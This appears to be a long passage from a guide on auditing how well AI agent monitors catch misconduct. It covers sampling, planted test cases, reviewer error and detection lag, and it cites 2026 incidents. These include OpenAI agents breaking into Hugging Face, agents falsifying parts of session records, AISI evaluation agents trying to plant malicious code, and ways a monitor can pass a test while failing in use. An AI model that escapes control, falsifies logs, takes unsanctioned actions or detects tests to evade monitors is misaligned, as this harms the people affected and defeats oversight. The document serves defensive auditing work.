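The same problem arose in a patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL. FindLaw's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* reproduces the 2023 ruling by a special master, an expert the court appointed to settle disputes over evidence. Deal Genius had read 2,397 of the emails that its search terms left behind and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Across the whole set, which had grown to 662,502 documents, this rate implied about 530 relevant documents. Because Deal Genius had found only two, the number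 could plausibly have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

Deal Genius then ran one more search term and found 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample. The special master found that the low elusion rate could be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search. A sample of that size had about a one-in-ten chance of including any of the 28, so their absence doesn't prove that Deal Genius sampled badly. The special master was still right to order the search, because a targeted search can find rare items that a random sample will nearly always miss.

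### When the people reading the sample make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that Pellworth's reviewers judged every flagged session correctly. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much this assumption can matter. In its invented example, reviewers have marked 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and software has set aside another 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents suggests that they contain 80,000 relevant ones, so recall appears to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But samples of the documents the reviewers read show that 25,000 of those marked relevant were irrelevant and 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant. The true recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

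The same article describes a real case from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. One review tool reported 100% recall because a sample of its discards contained nothing relevant. An expert then read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the process had sorted each document, and found that recall was 64%. Reviewers had wrongly rejected many relevant documents that were not among the tool's discards.

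The article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but judges have agreed with the argument. In lawsuits over insulin prices and over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, courts rejected plans to sample only the unread documents and required separate samples of the documents marked relevant, marked irrelevant and unread. Courts have been slower to say what recall is good enough. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that the court in the Uber case required the company to disclose its recall but declined to specify a percentage.

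Pellworth's auditor should also sample the flagged sessions that the filter or a reviewer dismissed. Of the 270 planted cases the monitor flagged, the firm escalated 184 and dismissed 86. If it escalates real cases at the same rate, its 400 confirmed cases imply about 190 more among the dismissed flags.

The people who read the audit sample also make mistakes, and when misconduct is rare, the estimate is distorted most by harmless sessions wrongly called bad. Suppose the 3,000 unflagged sessions in the sample are all harmless, but the reader wrongly calls one in 1,000 bad. The reader will report about three bad sessions, and the auditor will conclude that Pellworth missed about 10,000. A second expert can correct this with little work by checking only the few sessions that the first reader called bad.

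Readers also overlook real misconduct, and rechecking the cases they reported won't reveal the ones they missed. To measure how many they miss, the auditor can mix planted cases into the sample and count how many the readers find. Pellworth's own reviewers escalated 184 of the 230 planted cases they saw, or 80%. If people with the same skill read the audit sample, the auditor should divide the number of bad sessions they find by 0.8 to estimate the true number. Readers shouldn't know which sessions the monitor flagged, because people who expect a session to be harmless tend to judge it harmless.

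### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Almost all the sessions in a random sample of unflagged traffic are ones nobody would suspect. Of 3,000 unflagged sessions drawn at random from Pellworth's traffic, only about 12 would have scored between 60 and 70, just below the monitor's threshold. Yet reviewers who read 500 sessions from that band found five cases of serious misconduct.

Stratified sampling makes use of this difference. The auditor divides the sessions into groups by score, draws a separate random sample from each group, and gives each session read a weight equal to the number of sessions it represents. Suppose Pellworth's auditor spreads 3,000 readings like this:

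| Monitor's score | Sessions | Sessions read | Sessions that each one represents | Bad sessions found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 40,000 | 500 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| 30 to 60 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 30 | 9,000,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |

The 300,000 telephone sessions that the monitor never read have no score, so they need a group of their own.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* proposed this method in 2023 for measuring how many prohibited posts online platforms leave up. It points out that if the software sorts items into groups badly, the estimate becomes less precise but remains unbiased, because people make the final judgement on each sampled item. A related method, importance sampling, gives each session its own chance of selection, with higher chances for suspicious-looking sessions, and weights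 the results to correct for the unequal chances. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) applies importance sampling to rare categories, and *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines it with stratification to make the estimate less vulnerable to unreliable suspicion scores.

Like the below-threshold sampling that banks use, these methods reveal little about misconduct that the monitor scores as completely innocent. Pellworth's auditor read 1,500 sessions from the lowest group and found no bad ones, but by the rule of three the group could still contain up to 18,000. That limit is higher than the 10,000 from the simple random sample because the auditor took half the readings from other groups. Finding one bad session in the lowest group would have added 6,000 to the estimate.

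The result is still useful as a check on the planted cases, which gave a recall of 90%. Pellworth confirmed 400 real cases and probably dismissed about 190 others that the monitor had flagged. If the monitor missed another 400 near the threshold, it flagged 590 out of 990, or 60%, and further misses at lower scores would reduce that figure. Even with 130 misses, the low end of the plausible range for the top band, its recall would be only 82%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that real misconduct at Pellworth is subtler than the planted kind, so the auditor should write harder cases for the next test.

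### Using a second monitor

Capture-recapture, which can estimate how many actions are missing from two incomplete logs, also works for two detectors that examine the same sessions.

Suppose two monitors read the same batch of sessions, and investigators confirm which flags are real. The first monitor found 60 bad sessions, the second found 50, and 40 of these were the same. The first monitor therefore found 80% of the second one's cases, which puts the total at 75:

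(60 × 50) / 40 = 75

Together, the monitors found 70 different bad sessions, which leaves about five that neither found. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between 70 and 81. The auditor gets this estimate without reading any unflagged sessions, so the method takes far less work than random sampling.

The estimate depends on the two monitors making their mistakes independently. Suppose there were really 150 bad sessions, and 75 of them involved a kind of misconduct that neither monitor can recognise. The counts would be the same, so the auditor would again estimate a total of 75 bad sessions and a recall of 80% for the first monitor, although its true recall would be 40%. Shared blind spots always make recall look better than it is, and the auditor can't detect them from the counts.

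An Anthropic experiment shows how large the error can be even when the two detectors are very different. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each risky action or, in "auto mode", let a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decide. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one approval request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, including 800 that people had approved. People blocked 143, including six that the classifier had allowed, so both blocked 137.

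Because the number of dangerous commands is known, we can use these figures to test capture-recapture. The formula gives an estimate of 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 commands, which would put the classifier's recall at 96%. There were actually 1,053 commands, and its recall was 89%. The relative error is much larger for commands that both the classifier and the people missed, with an estimate of 35 when there were 110. The formula left out two-thirds of these joint misses because the commands that people noticed were also easier for the classifier to catch.

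Similar monitors tend to miss the same misconduct. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a monitor and used the highest of their five scores. The group caught 37% of unfamiliar kinds of misconduct on average, slightly less than the 39% a single monitor caught, because the five nearly always agreed. Adding detectors that measure how unusual a conversation is, rather than how harmful, raised the figure to 46%.

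A second detector should therefore use different evidence, such as customers' complaints or gaps in the accounts. Staff reports can also be used, but even a perfect match with them, like the one OpenAI reported, is weak evidence if there are few reports. With ten reports, a perfect match would support only the claim that recall is at least about 74%, even if those ten were typical of all misconduct.

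The auditor can treat a capture-recapture estimate as an upper limit on recall, because cases that are easy for one detector to catch are usually easy for others. If the estimate is below the recall the firm claims, the claim is probably false, but a higher estimate doesn't prove the claim.

### Recall and false alarms at the threshold in use

Any monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same setting. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both for each stage of its classifier. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A slower second stage rechecked everything the first had flagged, which cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

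The false alarm rate a firm can tolerate depends on how rare misconduct is. The best detector in *StepShield*, a benchmark by Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), caught 95.4% of misbehaving coding agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless runs. If 8.1% of runs are bad, as in the benchmark's main test set, about 60% of the detector's alerts would be genuine. If only 0.1% are bad, as in Pellworth's earlier monthly figures, about 1.7% would be.

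This is also why regulators shouldn't accept a single score such as accuracy, the share of all sessions that a monitor judges correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate at that base rate. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues criticise another common score, F1, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are genuine. If a monitor catches 99% of bad sessions and clears 99% of harmless ones, its F1 is 99% when half the sessions are bad but about 17% when one in 1,000 is. They multiply the two rates instead, which gives 98% in both cases. The product is fairer for comparing AI models, but it gives 50% both to a monitor that catches half of all misconduct with no false alarms and to one that catches all misconduct but flags half of all harmless sessions, so regulators should ask for the two rates separately.

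To see the trade-off at Pellworth, the auditor keeps the monitor's score for every planted case. Suppose 12 of the 30 missed cases scored between 60 and 70. Lowering the threshold to 60 would raise measured recall from 90% to 94%, but it would also flag the 40,000 real sessions in that band, about 110 more a day. Roughly one in 100 of those sessions would be a real case.

The auditor then has to check that the live monitor uses the threshold that was tested. If Pellworth ran the test at 60 and its live monitor at 70, the published figure would be 94% and the real one 90%. The auditor can check this in the monitor's log by looking up, for each day of the year, the highest-scoring session that the monitor did not flag and the lowest-scoring one that it did. If the threshold is 70, the highest unflagged score should be no more than 70 and the lowest flagged score should be above 70. If a session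 with a score of 84 went unflagged one day in August, somebody had raised the threshold or the flagging had failed. The auditor should also confirm that the live monitor uses the same model version and instructions as the tested one, and receives the same parts of the session record.

### Published recall figures

Several developers and researchers published figures in 2026 for the share of misbehaviour that AI monitors catch. The largest comparison, *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 AI models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and 1,505 harmless counterparts. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms.

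| Source | Test cases | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | 1,505 examples of unsafe, biased or rule-gaming answers | About 30% to over 90%, depending on the model | Varied widely |
| Feng and colleagues | Kinds of misconduct that the monitor had trained on | 91% | 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | Seven kinds that it had not trained on | 39% on average | 1% |
| Felicia and colleagues | 108 misbehaving runs by coding agents, based on real incidents | 95% | 5.6% |
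| Anthropic, two-stage classifier | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | 83% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, two-stage classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 94% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 89% | Not given |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 93% | Not given |

We can't use these figures to rank the monitors, because each test used different cases. Some are also less precise than they look. With only 52 real actions, the confidence interval for Anthropic's 83% is about 70% to 92%. An employee had refused each of those actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic calls the miss rate of 17% "the honest number", and it is more informative than the 94% for synthetic cases, despite its wider margin of error.

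The 93% figure is a good example of how to report a repeat test. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both shared and unseen attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns readers not to treat 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

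The fall from 91% to 39% in the test by Feng and colleagues is the most troubling result for anyone relying on planted cases. Recall for the seven unfamiliar kinds of misconduct ranged from 83% to zero. The researchers trained their monitor on a narrow set of examples to be sure which kinds were new to it, so a commercial monitor with broader training would probably recognise more of the seven. But when they trained a monitor on six of the kinds and tested it on the seventh, the extra variety clearly helped with only some of them.

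Training a monitor to fix one weakness can make another worse. *AutoMonitor-Bench* reports that further training on insecure code cut one small model's miss rate for such code from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for coding agents that gamed their instructions rose to 86%. So if Pellworth's supplier retrains the monitor to catch the false entries it missed, the auditor has to retest it on unauthorised payments and data disclosures as well.

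## Checking what happens after an alert and working back from known incidents

Pellworth's reviewers saw 230 planted cases and closed 46 of them as harmless. Retraining the monitor would not have prevented these mistakes, because it had already flagged all 46 cases. The auditor now has to find out whether reviewers make the same mistakes with real cases, and what the firm does about the cases they escalate. The auditor can then test the whole pipeline against misconduct discovered in other ways, such as through a customer's complaint.

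### Judging closed alerts again

Suppose 12,000 real alerts reached Pellworth's reviewers during the year. The reviewers escalated 400, all of them genuine, and closed the other 11,600. The auditor draws a random sample of 1,000 closed alerts, mixes in 100 escalated ones, and gives all 1,100 to two experts from outside the monitoring team. The experts see each session record as the reviewer saw it, without the reviewer's verdict or notes. Each expert judges every alert independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

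The auditor includes escalated alerts because experts who knew that a reviewer had cleared every session might be inclined to agree. The auditor also removes any record of later events, because a customer's complaint could make misconduct look obvious even if no reviewer could have spotted it at the time.

| Reviewer's decision | Experts find serious misconduct | Experts find none |
|---|---|---|
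| Escalated (100 sampled) | 100 | 0 |
| Closed (1,000 sampled) | 9 | 991 |

The experts agree with the reviewers on 1,091 of the 1,100 alerts, or 99%. This is weak evidence that reviewers catch real cases, because nearly all alerts are harmless and most are easy to close. Reviewers wrongly closed nine real cases in the 1,000 closed alerts that the experts checked, which implies about 104 in all 11,600. They therefore escalated 400 of roughly 504 real cases, or 79%. Because this estimate rests on only nine mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Still, the estimate is close to the 80% that reviewers achieved on planted cases, which suggests that those cases were about as hard to judge as the real ones that reach reviewers.

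According to Irwin Mitchell's *FCA review highlights gaps in financial crime controls*, 18% of financial firms in one review had no formal quality assurance for their anti-money-laundering work, including the handling of alerts.

### Why the reviewers closed 46 planted cases

A reviewer may close a real case because of poor judgement, lack of time or unclear instructions. Pellworth would need to respond with training, more staff or a better manual respectively, so the auditor has to work out which cause matters most. It helps to sort the planted cases by type and by whether more than ten alerts were waiting when a reviewer opened them.

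| Type of misconduct | Closed when the queue was short | Closed when the queue was long |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | 3 of 60 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Disclosure of customer data | 3 of 56 (5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| False entry in a file | 18 of 54 (33%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 24 of 170 (14%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |

The auditor planted the cases at random times, so those that arrived in busy periods should have been no harder than the rest. The rise from 14% to 37% therefore points to overload. If reviewers had always been as accurate as they were with a short queue, they would have wrongly closed about 33 cases instead of 46, so overload explains about 13 of the wrong closures.

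It doesn't explain the false entries, a third of which reviewers closed even when they had time. The auditor reads their notes and finds that they repeatedly gave the same reason, that the refund was correct and the customer lost nothing. The reviewers' manual defines serious misconduct as anything that costs a customer money. The reviewers followed the manual, but it didn't match the definition that Pellworth had agreed with the auditor. If a corrected manual brought the error rate for false entries down to 5%, it would save about 21 more cases. The remaining 12 or so are spread across all three types and are probably errors of judgement.

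Pellworth can check this diagnosis by changing the names and amounts in the missed cases and giving them to reviewers again on a quiet day. If reviewers now escalate a case, they probably lacked time before. If they close it again and give the same reason, more staff won't help. The auditor should also look at how often the two outside experts disagreed with each other, because reviewers can't apply a rule consistently if experts can't.

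Each reviewer saw only about 23 planted cases, too few to rank reviewers fairly. Even if ten reviewers were equally good, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one wrongly closed nine or more of them, about twice the average.

Management can also cause errors that look like a reviewer's poor judgement. The FCA describes a wholesale bank that processed salary payments linked to work on ships associated with people under sanctions. Under pressure to meet internal targets, its analysts had bypassed a mandatory escalation procedure and so missed important signs when reviewing the alerts. Retraining the analysts would not have removed that pressure. Pellworth's auditor should therefore ask how the firm assesses its reviewers. Reviewers judged on how many alerts they close per hour have a reason not to escalate, because escalations take longer to write up. Closures that bunch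 at the end of a shift, or identical notes on dozens of alerts, would suggest that reviewers are closing alerts to meet a target.

### Queues and detection lag

A correct alert is of little use if the firm acts on it too late. At a retail bank that the FCA examined, the software raised alerts about a newly sanctioned person, but the bank processed or released transactions before it restricted them. The FCA attributed this partly to poor prioritisation, weak hand-offs between teams, and manual processes that were inadequate when fewer staff were on duty.

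About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolved alerts about names within one working day on average, but more than a quarter took three to five days. Some firms could not produce figures on how long they took.

Pellworth agreed that a reviewer would open 95% of escalated cases within four hours of the bad action. For a planted case, the four hours start when the auditor inserts it. Reviewers opened 166 of the 184 escalated cases in time, or 90%, so Pellworth missed its target. Most of the 18 late cases had arrived at weekends. An average could have hidden the missed target. If reviewers had opened the 166 cases after one hour and the other 18 after 30 hours, the average lag would have been 3.8 hours, which is under the four-hour limit.

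Detection lag also leaves out every case that nobody caught. A firm could improve its figure by closing difficult alerts quickly, because wrongly closed cases aren't counted. The auditor should also report the share of all planted cases that reviewers caught within the deadline, which at Pellworth is 166 out of 300, or 55%.

A rule from the study of queues, known as Little's law, gives the auditor a way to check the firm's reported waiting times:

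average number waiting = arrivals per day × average wait in days

Pellworth's reviewers receive about 33 alerts a day. If alerts wait 3.8 hours on average, about five should be waiting at any moment. If hourly counts of the queue averaged 66, the true average wait would be two days, and something would be wrong with the firm's timestamps. The firm might be starting the clock when a reviewer opens an alert instead of when the alert arrives.

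### From escalation to response

Planted cases can't show whether staff respond properly, because the test controller reveals the test before anyone freezes an account or shuts down the agent. The auditor therefore has to follow up a random sample of Pellworth's 400 real escalations and look for evidence outside the monitoring team's files, such as the card processor's record of a reversed refund, the log of changes to the agent's permissions, and the results of the search for similar sessions.

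A case file marked "resolved" does not prove that the problem was resolved. At another retail bank in the FCA's findings, a card payment and an internal transfer went through after the bank had identified a customer whose assets it had to freeze. Staff had put markers on the customer's accounts but did not know how to restrict them. An auditor who checked only for the markers would have concluded that the accounts were restricted.

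The search for similar sessions can also find cases the monitor missed. One wholesale bank received an alert about a payment for controlled goods bound for Russia. It searched its older transactions and found a similar one that had passed screening because an intermediary in a third country had obscured the destination.

Suppose the auditor checks 60 of Pellworth's escalations. In 51, staff stopped the harm and searched for similar sessions within a day. In six, they stopped the harm but never searched, and in three, they recovered the money but left the agent with the permission it had misused. Pellworth had agreed that staff would stop the harm and search for similar sessions after every escalation, so any one of the nine failures refutes the statement.

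### Working back from known incidents

In a look-back, the auditor starts with known misconduct and works back through the pipeline. At Pellworth, the auditor lists every case that the firm learned of without its monitor, through complaints, accounting errors, staff reports and messages from other companies. For each case, the auditor establishes whether the monitor read the session, whether and when it raised a flag, who opened the alert, and what that person did. Cases that the monitor also caught stay on the list, because otherwise it would contain only failures.

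Suppose there are 40 such cases:

| What happened in the pipeline | Cases |
|---|---|
| The monitor never read the session | 3 |
| The monitor read it but did not flag it | 14 |
| The filter discarded the flag | 4 |
| A reviewer closed the alert | 3 |
| A reviewer escalated it | 16 |

Pellworth's pipeline caught 40% of these cases, compared with an estimated 59% of serious misconduct in the planted test. With only 40 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. The monitor itself missed more than a third of the cases, which fits the earlier sign that real misconduct at Pellworth is subtler than the planted kind.

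The 40 cases are not a random sample, however, because conspicuous misconduct is more likely to come to light. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 sessions. In 300 the result is conspicuous, such as missing money, and in 700 it is hidden, such as a false note. The pipeline catches 80% of the conspicuous cases and 30% of the hidden ones, or 450 in total. Customers and accountants discover 60 of the conspicuous cases and seven of the hidden ones. If the pipeline catches these at the same rates, it will have caught about 50 of the 67. The look-back would give a detection rate of 75%, when the true rate is 45%, and a capture-recapture estimate would be biased for the same reason.

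A look-back can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. If Pellworth catches a wrong refund and recovers the money overnight, the customer may never notice or complain, so that success is missing from the list. This matters most with incidents that reach the news, often because nobody stopped them in time. A single famous failure is therefore poor evidence of how often a company's monitoring works, though it can show clearly where the monitoring broke down.

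The FCA considers it good practice for firms to search past activity even when they don't suspect a breach. These searches can reveal inconspicuous cases that nobody has reported.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is the best-documented case to work back from. OpenAI published a technical report in August detailing what its staff noticed and when.

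| Date | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
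| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of a service that the agents had compromised | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself | Hugging Face contained it and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff investigated, stopped the evaluations, and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

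The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI did not immediately know what it had found. It learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

The lag is much shorter if the auditor counts from the earlier misconduct. Agents compromised the internal service on 26 June, and an alert reached a person the next day. The failure came afterwards, when staff correctly traced the activity but let it continue. A regulator who asked only how quickly OpenAI's alerts reached people would have seen a good figure for 27 June and missed this failure.

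The alerts came from general security tools, which watch networks and accounts. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' written reasoning had focused on internal coding instead of research work such as these evaluations. The company says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but an auditor would want to know whether engineers had adjusted the monitor after studying this incident, and how many other alerts it would have raised that week. Paging someone also doesn't guarantee a response, as the events of 27 June show.

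OpenAI now expects the people it pages to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. This rule would have made the June decision harder to justify, because the responders knew the activity was real. An auditor could test compliance by checking the time between each page and the pause, or the reason given for not pausing.

Hugging Face found the intrusion by using AI to sort through its security data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the records of the attack, so it had to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Others planning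 a look-back with AI could face the same problem.

### What an outside investigation could establish

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Two METR employees and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 session records. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

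OpenAI set the scope of METR's review, which covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July but not the company's own investigation. METR therefore did not examine why staff let the run continue on 27 June, which is the most important question for judging how people handled the alerts. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident should also establish which safeguards were active and what caused the misbehaviour, and could take weeks or months.

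OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reports that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR initially planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back after they raised questions about the data. The second time, it gave them a more complete set of records, though a small part of the agents' activity was still missing.

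METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the session records it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs shown to its monitors and graders. An outsider could check this by comparing the session records with a copy that the agents could not access. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

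### AISI's evaluation runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which it ran seven AI models 122 times in total, with internet access and with the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

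The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody at AISI noticed it until up to three days later, on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one test system. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

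AISI then re-read all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert analysis. It found most of the ten only through this wider search. If it had stopped at the run that triggered the alert, it would have concluded that one agent had misbehaved once. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run.

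### Getting the full list of incidents

A look-back depends on a complete list of incidents, but a company can decide which ones to disclose. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it alleged that the company had failed to monitor its experiments adequately and had misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

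The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to or from outsiders that described selected security incidents only in general terms. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

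The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't tell without the details. Suppose a company had 80 incidents and disclosed 27. If its monitor caught 24 of the disclosed incidents and 20 of the other 53, a look-back based on the public list would give a detection rate of 89%, while the full list would give 55%.

A regulator should therefore ask for a list of every known incident, including those the company considers trivial, before it asks how the monitor performed on any of them. It can check the list against internal security tickets, records of stopped runs and reports from affected organisations. Hugging Face, for example, knew about the break-in before OpenAI did.

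## Why a monitor can pass an audit and fail in use

Pellworth's pipeline caught an estimated 59% of serious misconduct in the planted test, but only 40% of the cases found through complaints, accounts and staff reports. Subtler misconduct may explain the gap, but a monitor can do well in a test and badly in use for several other reasons, most of which leave signs an auditor can look for.

Suppose Pellworth has dropped its 95% claim and now tells customers that its monitor flags about 90% of serious misconduct. An audit in January confirms the figure. A customer who books in July needs to know whether it is still true.

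### Volkswagen's laboratory results

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that performed differently in tests than in use. American regulators approved new cars using a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too.

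According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the full emission controls only during tests. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulator retested them and found emissions still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators withheld approval of its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

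The researchers exposed the problem without seeing the code. They took the same measurement in the laboratory and on the road, and the results differed too much to be an accident. An auditor can compare a firm's test copy with its production pipeline in the same way, as long as the firm gets no notice of the production test.

A monitor can also pass an audit by detecting signs of the test itself, even if nobody intended to cheat. Pellworth's planted cases use dummy card numbers so that no real money moves. If an engineer had added a rule that flags any session with an invalid card number, the monitor would flag every planted case that involved a payment but could still miss real theft. Harmless versions of these cases with the same dummy numbers would reveal the rule, because the monitor would flag them too. The auditor can then ask the card processor for test numbers that look like ordinary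 ones.

### Confirming what is in service

A test result applies only to the set-up that produced it. The auditor therefore lists everything that affects the monitor's output: its model and instructions, the threshold, the parts of the session record it receives, and the model that runs the agent. The list also includes the filter's rules if the result covers the whole pipeline.

Instructions, thresholds and rules are short pieces of text, so Pellworth's software can hash them every hour and add the hash to the audit trail. If the hash matches the tested version's all year, the text probably never changed. But Pellworth's own software calculates the hash, so it could keep reporting the old one after someone changed the instructions.

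Models are harder to check because they usually run on a supplier's computers. Pellworth sees only the model's name, and the supplier may change the model behind it. Scher and Thiergart discuss using trusted execution environments to verify treaties between states. These are protected parts of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved. An inspector could use one to confirm that the code and weights being evaluated are the same as those in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, but this is less of a concern when the deployer is a travel agency. They also note that physical access can often substitute for this technology.

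A cheaper check is to repeat the evaluation on the live system. The auditor keeps 200 session records from the January test, half of them containing misconduct, and runs them through the live monitor at an unannounced time in July. AI monitors don't always give the same record the same score, so the auditor has to measure the normal variation first. Suppose the tested version changes its verdict on about two of the 200 records when rerun. If the live monitor changes its verdict on 14, chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and Pellworth has to find out what has changed. This check works even if nobody at the firm knows that the supplier has updated the model. It can't detect a change that affects only kinds of misconduct that don't appear in the 200 records.

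### Changes after the audit

Much of what changes after an audit is outside the monitor. In April, Pellworth's AI provider replaces the model behind the agent. In June, Pellworth allows the agent to issue travel vouchers, and in September it starts using the agent for business customers. The monitor hasn't changed since it passed in January, but its instructions don't mention vouchers, and it has never processed a session with a business customer.

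An auditor can detect a change in use since the audit by comparing the tools, channels and customer types in current session records with those in the planted cases. If 12% of July's sessions involve vouchers and none of January's planted cases did, the January result applies to at most 88% of July's sessions.

Regulators can require testing once a year, after every significant change, or continuously. Suppose they test every January, and an update in April lowers the monitor's recall from 90% to 70%. If the agent misbehaves about 1,000 times a year, the monitor will miss about 150 extra cases before the next audit.

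With six planted cases a week, Pellworth would probably notice a fall in recall much sooner. It could investigate whenever the monitor misses six or more of the 24 cases in a four-week period. At a recall of 90%, that would happen by chance only about once in three years. At 70%, it would happen in 77% of four-week periods, so Pellworth would probably discover the fall within a month, after about 17 extra misses. But if recall fell only to 85%, each period would have a 14% chance of triggering an investigation, and the fall could go unnoticed for half a year or more.

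| Approach | What it can detect | Usual delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit with 300 cases | Falls in recall of roughly seven points or more | Up to a year | A fault can begin the day after the audit |
| Test after each change | Falls caused by changes that the firm knows about | Days | A supplier's unannounced update doesn't trigger it |
| Six planted cases a week | Large falls from any cause | Weeks | There are too few cases to measure small falls |

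The three approaches work best together. Continuous planting gives an early warning, and the annual audit gives a more precise figure. Only the test after a change can prevent harm, because the firm can run it before the new model or tool reaches customers. The deployer and the regulator therefore have to agree in advance which changes require a test. These should include a new model, a new tool with access to money or personal data, and a new type of customer. Correcting a spelling mistake in the monitor's instructions probably shouldn't require a test. But a firm could describe larger edits as spelling corrections, so the auditor should sample the changes that the firm considered too small to test.

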